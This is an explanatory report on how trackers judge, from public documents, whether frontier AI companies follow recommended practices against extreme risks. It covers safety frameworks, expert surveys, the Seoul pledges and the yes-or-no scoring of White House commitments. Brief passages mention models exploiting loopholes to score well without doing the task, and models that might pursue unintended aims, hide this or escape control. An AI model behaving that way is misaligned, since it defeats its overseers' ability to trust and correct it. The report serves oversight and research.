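# Judging from Public Information Whether Frontier AI Companies Follow Recommended Practices Against Extreme Risks

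## What is assessed, by whom, and from which documents

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish a good deal about how they handle the dangers of those models. These companies, along with experts and governments, have also recommended practices that should make a catastrophe less likely, such as testing a model before release or guarding it against theft. Trackers are outside people or organisations that use the published material to score each company on such practices. The value of the scores depends on what the trackers set out to measure and which documents they had.

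An extreme risk is a risk that advanced AI will cause mass death, damage on a comparable scale, or a permanent loss of human control. A model that enabled someone with basic laboratory training to produce a pandemic virus would pose one. Trackers often score extreme risks together with other kinds of harm, such as breaches of privacy. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, uses 37 indicators, each a single checkable question. Nine of them concern current harms, including harms to user privacy, so a company's overall grade covers more than extreme risk.

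A frontier AI company develops models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, but which other companies count is a matter of judgment. For its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute started from the 11 April standings on the public leaderboard Arena, considered which companies were still investing in frontier systems, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It selected nine companies, including DeepSeek, which it kept for one more edition even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time.

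A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with such frameworks in November 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. It describes the contents as tests and safeguards that developers intend to implement, so a tracker can use these texts as evidence of what companies plan to do, but not as proof that they have done it.

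Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company says it will need further safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found thresholds in nine. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development.

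A company publishes a system card, also called a model card, with a particular model to report its tests and safeguards, whereas the framework sets out what the company will do with its models in general. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, covers trials of how much the model helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons, and the model's score on a public biology benchmark.

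### Four questions about one practice

Readers of scorecards tend to conflate what a company has promised, what it does, whether that is adequate, and how much of it the company discloses. A company can do well on some of these and poorly on others for the same practice, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release.

Nine of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain commitments on when or how often the company will test, but some of these commitments are firmer than others. xAI, for example, described the thresholds and procedures in its framework as ones it "may utilize", so it is unclear what would count as breaking the commitment.

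There is some evidence that companies act on the results of their safety tests. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because their own pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. A company that ran its tests only for show would have little reason to add these safeguards. However, this account relies on what the three companies reported about themselves.

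Compliance means doing what a recommendation, pledge or law calls for. A practice is adequate if carrying it out would keep risk at an acceptable level, which is a harder standard. A company can test every model on schedule and still use tests too weak to find the danger. "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims", a June 2025 post by Zach Stein-Perlman in *AI Lab Watch*, the newsletter that accompanies his scorecard of AI companies, criticized companies that had run tests and published reports on them. The Future of Life Institute raised a different doubt a year later, when it found that no company had run trials with human participants, of the kind Anthropic once ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for the flagship models in its index.

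OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.5 shows that a company can go a long way on the other three questions and still leave this one open. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined the model around its release in April 2026. OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in the safeguards, and that outside testers working for it had confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious attempt to get round its protections against cyber misuse. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test that final version. OpenAI had allowed outside testing and discussed the outcome publicly, but outsiders had only its word that the safeguards worked as released.

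xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the company had committed to sharing evaluation results. The missing card is evidence about disclosure, but by itself it does not settle whether xAI tested the model, since a company that tested and did not publish the results would look the same from outside as one that never tested.

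More disclosure can also make a company look worse. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A company could do this and still keep a promise to test before public release, but its staff would be using the model widely before outsiders finished testing it. The institute could criticise OpenAI for this because OpenAI had answered the question. No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use.

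Some researchers state that they measure only disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, awards up to 100 points for what a developer makes public about its main model, regardless of the model's quality. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), though part of the fall may be due to changes the researchers made to some of the indicators. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, but these scores don't show which company tests its models better.

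### Who controls the evidence

Companies write most of what trackers read. They draft their own safety frameworks and can revise them at any time. Stelling and colleagues complain that, without a log of changes and reasons, an outsider can hardly tell a sensible revision from one that weakens the framework. System cards vary in depth, sometimes between two models from the same company. Research papers give more technical detail, but they only show what a team did at one time. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic described open-ended attempts to provoke harmful behaviour in a model. Years later, Stelling and colleagues were unsure whether to give the company credit for this, because it might have stopped doing it.

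Blog posts, help pages and press releases fill some of the gaps, if a tracker can find them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on pledges made to the US government from 2023 on. It reports that companies often take documents down or bury important ones several layers deep on their websites.

A company has less control over its executives' testimony and interviews, because a legislator or journalist chooses the questions and the transcript stays on the record. Outsiders also choose the questions in surveys. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute emailed the companies 35 questions on topics such as whistleblower protection and outside testing, which companies seldom describe in full. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not,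 though xAI had answered for earlier editions. Survey answers are still the companies' own accounts, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot check such claims independently and has to assume that official reports are true.

Press reports are the main evidence about a company's internal conduct that is published without its approval. The institute credits investigative journalists with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. These reports depend on insiders being willing to talk.

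Outsiders can also test a model themselves after its release. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker based on such tests in December 2026. One test measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developers did not produce these results, but they only show how a product behaves, not what its developer had promised or what it checked before release. Outsiders need the company's permission to test a model before release.

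### From a standard to a score

Any assessment of this kind goes through five steps: choosing a standard, turning it into indicators, collecting evidence, scoring, and combining the scores.

What counts as good conduct depends on the standard used. Wang and colleagues judged companies by the eight commitments they had made to the White House. SaferAI, the research nonprofit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, used risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the researchers describe their benchmark as aspirational. A company can therefore get a low mark from SaferAI without having broken any promise.

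A standard is usually too general to score directly, so assessors break it into indicators. The first White House commitment asks for internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. Wang and colleagues turned this commitment into three indicators: whether the company red-teams internally, whether it has outsiders do so, and whether the exercises cover the risks that the commitment lists. The choice of indicators also depends on what evidence is available. The Future of Life Institute has no indicator for what companies spend on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy, because companies rarely publish the figure. The grade therefore leaves out this spending, even though it matters a great deal to extreme risk.

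Assessors next search for evidence, following a rule about which sources to admit. Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies had deliberately published, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They reasoned that this was fairer because each company then controls its own score. As a result, their study leaves out anything a company would prefer to hide. Stelling and colleagues used only the safety frameworks, partly because larger companies publish more papers and would have gained an advantage from volume alone. The Future of Life Institute admits nearly all sources, including press reports and survey answers.

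Every tracker also needs an evidence cut-off, the date after which it considers no new evidence. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, and their scores do not reflect the change. Because companies revise their policies this often, readers should check the cut-off before they look at the score.

The last two steps are scoring the evidence and combining the scores. A tracker can mark each indicator yes or no, rate it on a percentage scale, or give all the evidence to experts who assign a letter grade. It can then weight all indicators equally, weight some more heavily, or let each expert decide the weighting.

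### The main trackers

Four assessments come up most often, and their makers are quite different. Wang and colleagues are academics, and SaferAI specialises in risk management. The Future of Life Institute campaigns as well as publishing grades, which seven outside experts assign. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, announced the July 2026 results with the words "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff". AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Stein-Perlman, who rebuilt its scorecard from scratch in May 2025. In *I made a new safety scorecard*, he also introduced a companion site on companies' tests for dangerous abilities and called it approximately the only analysis of those tests he knew of. The site has not been updated since 1 September 2025.

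Some of the four trackers draw on each other's work. To grade safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence supplied by SaferAI, although its own reviewers do the scoring. For technical safety research, it builds on the list that Stein-Perlman kept. When two trackers agree about a company, they may have relied on the same evidence.

| Tracker | Who runs it | What it reads | Still updated? |
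|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments study | Wang and colleagues, at Brown, Harvard and Stanford | Only material the companies published themselves | No: a single study, with evidence up to 31 December 2024 |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI, a research nonprofit | Only the companies' safety frameworks | Yes: last update July 2026 |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, with a panel of outside experts | Company documents, press reports, benchmark results, survey answers | Yes: twice a year, latest edition July 2026 |
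| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | Public information on companies' safety practices, including their research | No update since 15 September 2025 |

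## Which practices have been recommended against extreme risks

Trackers take most of the practices they score from surveys of experts, government lists, pledges that companies have signed, and risk management in older industries such as aviation. Some practices have far more support than others. In a 2023 survey, 98% of experts wanted companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, but fewer than half wanted companies to tell one another before releasing a powerful model.

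### What experts support

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a survey about companies that aim to build AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what these companies should do, from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). The researchers drew the statements from what companies already did or planned to do, from the literature, and from conversations with experts.

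The average rating was 1.39, and only 4.5% of ratings indicated disagreement. The five highest-rated practices each averaged 1.8 or 1.9: assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, having third parties audit the model, restricting how people can use it, and hiring outside red teams. The lowest-rated were notifying other companies before deployment (0.4), not deploying a model far more capable than any existing one (0.6), and letting researchers from rival companies examine a model before release (0.7). Notifying other companies was the only practice without majority support. About 42% agreed with it, and most other respondents were neutral or unsure.

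Company employees were more favourable overall than academics or people from civil society, but they seemed less supportive of some practices that would restrict their employers. Their average rating for pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear was 1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else. For notifying a government before deployment, it was 0.5, against 1.5 for academics. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 25 company employees and 13 academics, the sample could easily have been too small to detect a real one.

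The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, had two evaluators review the paper. They were generally positive but worried that the sample leaned towards people who already favoured strict safety norms. They also noticed that employees of AI companies were partly rating their own employers' practices, since over 40% of respondents worked at these companies and some statements described what the companies already did or planned.

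Their other main criticism was that the statements were too abstract to force respondents to weigh costs, such as the significant product delays that red-teaming or third-party audits might cause. The survey researchers also suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, though they saw the result as a foundation for more detailed standards. *New Survey*, a blog post by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues summarising the results, lists all 50 statements. The one on audits reads in full: "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." Anyone scoring a company on this for a tracker has to decide how long an audit should last, how much access the auditor needs, and who counts as a third party, because the survey doesn't specify any of these.

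*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked experts whether 27 measures would be effective. Of the 303 experts approached, 76 completed the survey, and about 8% of those worked in industry. They judged each measure against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The survey had no separate category for loss of control over an AI system, so the results provide little evidence about one of the main extreme risks.

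The researchers then picked out eight priority measures. More than 40% of the experts had included each of these in their preferred combination of ten, and more than half agreed that it would work against each of the four kinds of risk. The eight are:

- outside audits of models before deployment
- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information
- whistleblower protections
- risk assessments before deployment
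- governance structures focused on risk, such as a board risk committee
- thresholds for intolerable risk, set by a third party, that trigger an immediate halt
- filtering of what users put into a model and what comes out
- outside assessment of how a company tests for dangerous capabilities

The researchers told the experts to rate these measures assuming that the law required each one, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. An audit that a company arranges voluntarily, with an auditor it picked and paid, could be much less effective. The researchers also warn that an expert who considers a measure effective may still oppose it because of its cost.

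More fundamentally, expert agreement is not evidence that a practice works. Both surveys collected experts' judgments, and neither compared outcomes at companies that followed a practice with outcomes at companies that didn't. Uuk and colleagues call for data on incident rates and concrete safety outcomes. Such data will be hard to get for extreme risks, because comparing companies this way would require waiting for several catastrophes to happen.

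The two surveys are also not fully independent, because the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues took many of its measures from the 2023 survey, and Dreksler worked on both. Three of the six researchers on the 2024 survey were at the Future of Life Institute, which publishes one of the main trackers.

A later survey, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), covered only thresholds and gathered answers from 166 experts in autumn 2024. Most agreed that a company should disclose publicly when one of its models crosses a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do. Participants also saw a risk that companies would underestimate dangers, deliberately or not, to stay below their thresholds. The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good tool, though some participants volunteered doubts. Most safety frameworks depend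 on thresholds, so a tracker that gives credit for having them relies on the assumption that they are a good tool, which experts have not properly examined.

### Lists and pledges

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) appeared a few days before the summit on AI safety that Britain hosted that November. It sets out nine processes, the broadest of which is "responsible capability scaling". A company following it assesses risks before developing and deploying a model, fixes thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if those safeguards are not in place. Six more processes matched commitments that many leading companies had made to the White House in July 2023:

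- evaluating and red-teaming models
- sharing information with governments and others
- securing model weights
- giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities
- labelling AI-generated material
- researching the risks of AI

The government added two of its own, preventing misuse and controlling what goes into the training data.

This list is a weak basis for criticising a company. The government described it as a snapshot of promising ideas, said it was not mandating any combination of them, and conceded that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, six companies published their own safety policies around the same time, so readers could compare those policies with the list, but a company that left out a practice had not broken a promise.

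The Frontier AI Safety Commitments carry more weight because the companies agreed to them. The UK and South Korean governments announced the commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more had joined by February 2025.

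Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, check how close its models came to them, and explain how it would keep risks below them. If no safeguards could keep risks below the thresholds, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Signatories also promised to assign responsibility and resources for this work within the company, to be open about how they carried it out, and to explain what part outsiders played in checking it.

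These promises are voluntary and give the companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and judges for itself whether a model stays below them. It may also change its approach as the science develops, provided that it discloses the change publicly and gives reasons. A company with very permissive thresholds could therefore comply with the wording of the pledge while accepting a high level of risk.

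An early version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three companies it covered already had policies that set conditions for stopping development and deployment if safeguards proved insufficient. These policies predated the deadline for all signatories to publish a framework.

The industry's own account is narrower. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes what the forum's members, a group of leading AI developers, use or are researching to limit severe harm from their models. It covers five kinds of mitigation:

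- limiting what a model knows or can do
- training it to behave well
- detecting dangerous use and stepping in
- controlling who has access
- helping governments and others build their own defences

It deliberately leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. The forum acknowledges weaknesses, for instance that people may be able, with relatively modest effort, to restore knowledge that a company has removed from a model. Such an admission is more credible from the companies' own association than from a critic, because the association has a strong incentive to present its members' safeguards favourably.

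These lists are a small part of a large literature. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 mitigations from only 13 documents and sorted them into 23 groups. The largest groups were testing and auditing, with 127 mitigations, and risk management, with 125. The researchers point out that "risk management" covers so many activities that a company could do almost anything about risk and claim to be managing it. Methods for aligning models with human goals and values came up rarely, although the researchers consider them fundamental to addressing catastrophic risk. Many of the mitigations were not tied to any particular risk.

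The researchers caution that how often a mitigation appears doesn't show how important it is. The totals also don't measure independent support. The 13 documents include the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the UK government's list, and an earlier edition of the AI Safety Index. Several of these borrowed from the others, so one proposal can be counted many times.

### A method from older industries

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its scheme has four parts: identifying risks, partly by having red teams look for dangers that nobody has thought of; analysing and evaluating those risks; treating them with safeguards; and governing the process by settling who makes decisions and who checks those decisions.

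The analysis begins with a risk tolerance, the most risk considered acceptable. The US aviation regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI has no comparable figure, and Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had explicitly set such a tolerance.

A risk tolerance is hard to use from day to day, so the company translates it into pairs of measurable indicators. A key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, approximates how dangerous the model is. A key control indicator, such as how difficult it would be to steal the model, approximates how well the safeguards work. Once the model reaches a given level on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a corresponding level on the control indicator.

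In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a company wants to keep the chance of its model causing $500 million of economic damage below 1% a year. It calculates that a model scoring 60% on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, would exceed this limit unless the company protected it at "security level 3" on a scale of resistance to theft. If the model scores 60% and the company has not reached that level of security, the company must pause development until it does.

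The numbers come from a model of how the harm would occur. The company breaks the attack into steps, and experts estimate how much the AI would raise the chance of success at each one. For example, they might work out which tasks a model would have to master before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. The model is then tested on those tasks. Any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator determine the third. For the gravest risks, companies have few safeguards to choose from, and they can usually adjust only how capable they let the model become.

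This scheme would make it much easier to check whether a company had complied, because an outsider could see the limit, the test score and the required safeguard. But Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot link test scores to real-world risk, so a company that filled in all the figures today could look more rigorous than it was.

Most of these researchers worked at SaferAI, whose rating standards are similarly high. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score only 54%.

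### What each practice involves

The table shows how much support each main kind of practice has. The two surveys worded their items differently, so the table uses the closest match in each. The last column gives examples and is not exhaustive.

| Practice | Average rating from Schuett and colleagues (−2 to 2) | Experts who thought it effective, by kind of risk, from Uuk and colleagues | Also in |
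|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | 1.9 | 70–86% (as part of a risk assessment) | UK government, Seoul commitments, Campos and colleagues |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1.8 | 51–84% (filtering) | UK government, Campos and colleagues, Frontier Model Forum |
| Model weight security | 1.4 | Not among the eight priorities | UK government, Seoul commitments, Campos and colleagues |
| Monitoring for misaligned behaviour | No close match | No close match | Campos and colleagues, Frontier Model Forum |
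| Pause commitments | 1.6 | 51–78% | UK government, Seoul commitments, Campos and colleagues |
| Risk governance | 1.4 (board risk committee) | 59–79% | UK government, Seoul commitments, Campos and colleagues |
| Outside testing and audit | 1.8 | 62–87% | UK government, Seoul commitments, Campos and colleagues |
| Incident reporting | 1.7 | 70–91% | UK government, Campos and colleagues |
| Whistleblower protection | No close match | 66–75% | Campos and colleagues |

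In a dangerous-capability test, the company tries to get the model to do something that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping to design a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. The result determines which other safeguards the company needs, so a weak test can lead the company to use too few. Campos and colleagues want testers to try at least as hard as a real attacker would, and to repeat the tests during training and after release, because people find ways to get more out of a model over time. They also expect that the tests will eventually not be enough. Once a model is clearly able to cause serious harm, the company would need evidence that it won't, and as of early 2025 nobody had shown how to provide this with high confidence.

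Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop criminals, terrorists and hostile states from using a model's dangerous abilities. A company can remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter for content such as malware or viral genome sequences, and restrict who can use the most dangerous features. Each measure has known gaps, so developers combine several. The Frontier Model Forum points out, for example, that removing all the relevant science from the training data would severely damage the model's usefulness, because much of it also serves medicine and cyber defence. Measures that run on the company's own servers, such as filters and user checks, do nothing once anyone can download the model and run it themselves.

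The same is true when somebody steals a model. Weight security is meant to prevent this through measures such as isolating the computers that store the weights, allowing only approved software on them, and watching for employees who might leak or sell a copy. Most respondents to a survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed that security should eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies. Surprisingly, Uuk and colleagues left security out of their eight priorities, even though a theft would defeat many other safeguards. This is probably partly because a measure had to do well against all four kinds of risk, including bias, which has little to do with stealing a model.

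Monitoring for misaligned behaviour addresses the risk of losing control of a model, which might pursue aims its developers did not intend and perhaps hide this from them. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers can use some of the tools that catch misuse, including probes (simple classifiers trained to detect warning signs) and classifiers that check a model's outputs. Campos and colleagues want monitoring to start during training, since a model could escape control before anyone deploys it. Neither survey included a direct question about this practice, so a tracker that includes it relies on the argument for it rather than on any measured consensus.

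A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the company can't keep its risks within stated limits. It covers every kind of extreme risk and is the fallback when other safeguards fail. Of all the recommended promises, keeping this one would put a company at the greatest disadvantage, because competitors could continue. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* notes that it remained unclear whether companies could coordinate a pause.

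Risk governance is about who inside the company can say no to a risky decision. Campos and colleagues recommend that a named senior manager be responsible for each risk, that a separate chief risk officer challenge that manager's decisions, and that the board oversee both. Internal auditors should report to the board so that the people they audit can't pressure them. This arrangement protects against the temptation to play down a danger when a release is due. Some of the support for it may be shallow, since a quarter of those who answered the 2023 survey question on "enterprise risk management", a standard term in other industries, said they didn't know what to think.

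Outsiders can test a company's model, assess how the company carries out its own tests, or audit its governance, meaning how it makes decisions. These checks are meant to catch dangers that the company misses or has an interest in overlooking. Experts rated testing the model highest, at 1.8, and governance audits at 1.3. Uuk and colleagues envisage auditors who can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, which can reveal abilities that an ordinary user would not find. Some of their respondents worried about auditors' independence and competence, and about the lack of standard methods.

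Incident reporting lets others learn from a company's mistakes. Schuett and colleagues asked experts about a version in which companies report accidents and near misses to governments and to one another. Supporters often point to aviation, where this kind of reporting has a long history. Uuk and colleagues also found strong support, although one expert cautioned that recipients could get more reports than they could handle. Neither version requires companies to tell the public, so a company could report every incident properly without leaving any public evidence for a tracker to find.

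Whistleblower protection helps when a company hides a problem or its managers don't want to hear about it. A company should give employees a clear way to raise concerns, promise not to retaliate, and avoid contracts that stop them from criticising it after they leave. The practice is missing from the 50 statements of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, but it was among the eight priorities a year later, so a tracker that relied on the older lists would have omitted it.

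### Where the recommendations conflict

The recommendations disagree most sharply about who should decide when a risk is too high. The Seoul commitments leave this to the company. Uuk and colleagues asked about limits set by a third party, such as a regulator or standards body. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the limits through a democratic process, and accept company limits only while there is no regulation. Most participants in the survey by Schuett, Choi and colleagues wanted several groups to decide together. A company that sets its own limits and explains them carefully would therefore do well by the Seoul standard but badly by the other three.

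There is also less agreement about pausing than the 2023 rating of 1.6 suggests. The rated statement called for a pause when a company detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", a phrase respondents could each interpret differently. The Seoul signatories promised to stop only if safeguards could not reduce the risk, whereas the version that Uuk and colleagues tested requires an immediate halt when the limit is breached.

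Checks on customers are a smaller example. No respondent to the 2023 survey disagreed that companies should screen people before giving them access to powerful models. A year later, 9% of experts in the other survey thought companies could not yet do this reliably, the highest share for any of the 27 measures. Both groups could be right, since the first was saying what companies should do and the second what they can do.

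Companies' internal use of models before release, for example to write code, gets less attention than it deserves. In a 2023 survey, the statement that companies should treat internal use like external release received only moderate support and ranked 45th out of 50. But the UK government warned that a high-risk model could do harm during internal use or if someone stole it.

Finally, the recommendations allow some secrecy. The Seoul signatories may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The 2023 statements on publishing risk assessments and the results of outside scrutiny contain similar exceptions. These exceptions are sensible, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help someone steal them, but they also allow a company to follow a recommendation while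 publishing very little about the practice.

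## Yes-or-no scoring of pledges, and what a company's silence shows

A company that keeps its security arrangements private can look the same from outside as a company that has none. Anyone scoring companies only on public evidence has to score both, and Wang and colleagues gave both a 0 in their study of the White House commitments. Every score in that study is either 0 or 1, which makes it the easiest of the main assessments to follow, but also makes the treatment of missing evidence very important.

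### From eight pledges to 480 scores

Sixteen companies made the commitments. Seven, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Several, such as Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, are not frontier AI companies. Some of the commitments, such as protecting children or training workers to use AI, have little to do with extreme risks.

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. They took the wording of every indicator from the commitments, so a company could lose points only for something it had promised. With 16 companies, this gave 480 scores. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found company documents good enough to show it had kept that part of the pledge, and 0 if the documents fell short or they found none. They preferred yes-or-no scores because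 narrow questions leave less room for a scorer's opinion, though they accept that such scores lose detail.

They searched for evidence in three stages. First, they collected each company's main documents by hand, including blog posts, model cards, research papers, product policies and safety frameworks. Next, for every pairing of a company with an indicator, they ran a script that asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator's text. They read the pages Perplexity linked to and did not rely on its answers. Finally, they pooled the sources for each pairing, leaving out anything published after 31 December 2024.

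Two of the researchers then scored all 480 pairings separately, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement. But when scores split about evenly between 0 and 1, two people guessing at random would agree half the time, so 76% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, and they wrote more specific criteria as they went along.

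The companies had promised to store and work with model weights "in an appropriately secure environment", without defining what was appropriate. To score this commitment yes or no, the researchers gave a point only if a company described security controls that protected the weights in particular. Cohere got no point for following SOC 2, a general security standard. Anthropic got the point because it described measures aimed at protecting weights, including two-party controls, which prevent anyone from acting alone.

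Two further indicators came from the same commitment. One covers programmes to detect insider threats, and the other covers giving access to the weights only to people who need it for their jobs.

The resulting questions are much easier to score than the original pledge, but they are less demanding. "Appropriately" was the only word in that part of the pledge that set a standard of protection, and the criterion has no equivalent, so a company could get the point for controls that a skilled thief would easily defeat.

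Even with written criteria, some scores look inconsistent. On limiting access, Cohere got a zero because it described limits on access to its cloud infrastructure, not to model weights specifically. Google got the point, although the only reason given in the preprint's appendix is that it restricts access to personnel with a business need, with no mention of weights.

### How the companies scored

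OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. Each yes-or-no indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI led Anthropic by only one indicator.

The average differs slightly between versions of the paper. The preprint gives 52%. The version published at a 2025 conference gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, while the company scores it lists average 52.5%. These differences are too small to matter. In every version, the companies had publicly shown that they kept, on average, a little over half of their pledges.

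The averages for the individual commitments vary far more. The table uses the preprint's figures, because the published version does not give all eight.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and labelling of AI-generated material | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 50% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
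| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Model weight security | 3 | 17% |

The companies scored lowest on model weight security. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three possible points, and Amazon and Google each got one.

The published version gives 17% for weight security in its abstract but 22.9% in its results. The difference probably comes from how Palantir was scored. The preprint's appendix gives Palantir all three points by default, because the researchers did not believe it developed frontier models, but the summary table gives it zero. The other companies earned eight of the 48 available points, which is 16.7%, and adding Palantir's three brings the figure to 22.9%. Adding them also lowers the number of companies that scored zero from eleven to ten.

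Default points also explain much of the high score for watermarking. Half of the companies had no flagship model that produced images or audio, so they had nothing to watermark, and the researchers generally gave them the points anyway. The companies that did make such models averaged about 84%, which would still be the highest figure in the table. But the defaults affect how the companies rank. Anthropic got four points this way, and without those four indicators in its total, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 76.9%, almost level with Google.

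The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. Part of this gap, which Wang and colleagues call striking, comes from the scoring method. Companies got two points just for being members of the forum, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Those points account for up to 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The rest may come from real differences in conduct, or just from large AI developers writing more about their models.

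The indicator on what red-teaming covered is probably the most useful one for extreme risks. To get the point, a company had to test for every danger listed in the pledge, including help with biological weapons, hacking, tool use, and a model's ability to copy itself. Only OpenAI and Anthropic did. Google's report on its Gemini models covered biological and chemical threats but not tool use, and Microsoft's published testing tool left out self-replication.

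Wang and colleagues therefore made three recommendations. Commitments should be precise, stating both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They should be targeted, so that a company which hardly develops models does not promise to protect model weights. And the public should be able to check them, for instance through a report from each company six months after it signs. A promise to report would make scores much easier to interpret, because a company that then published nothing would have broken its word.

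### What a zero can mean

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish. A company could keep the other seven, tell nobody, and score zero on them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that security may be a good reason to keep some details private, and that a company may not be free to disclose what it has shared with a government or another company.

The researchers still think it is reasonable to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these commitments publicly, with a lot of attention, and have said that they support transparency. On weight security, the researchers point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators. If Microsoft can describe how it controls access to its models, other companies could probably publish something similar without helping thieves.

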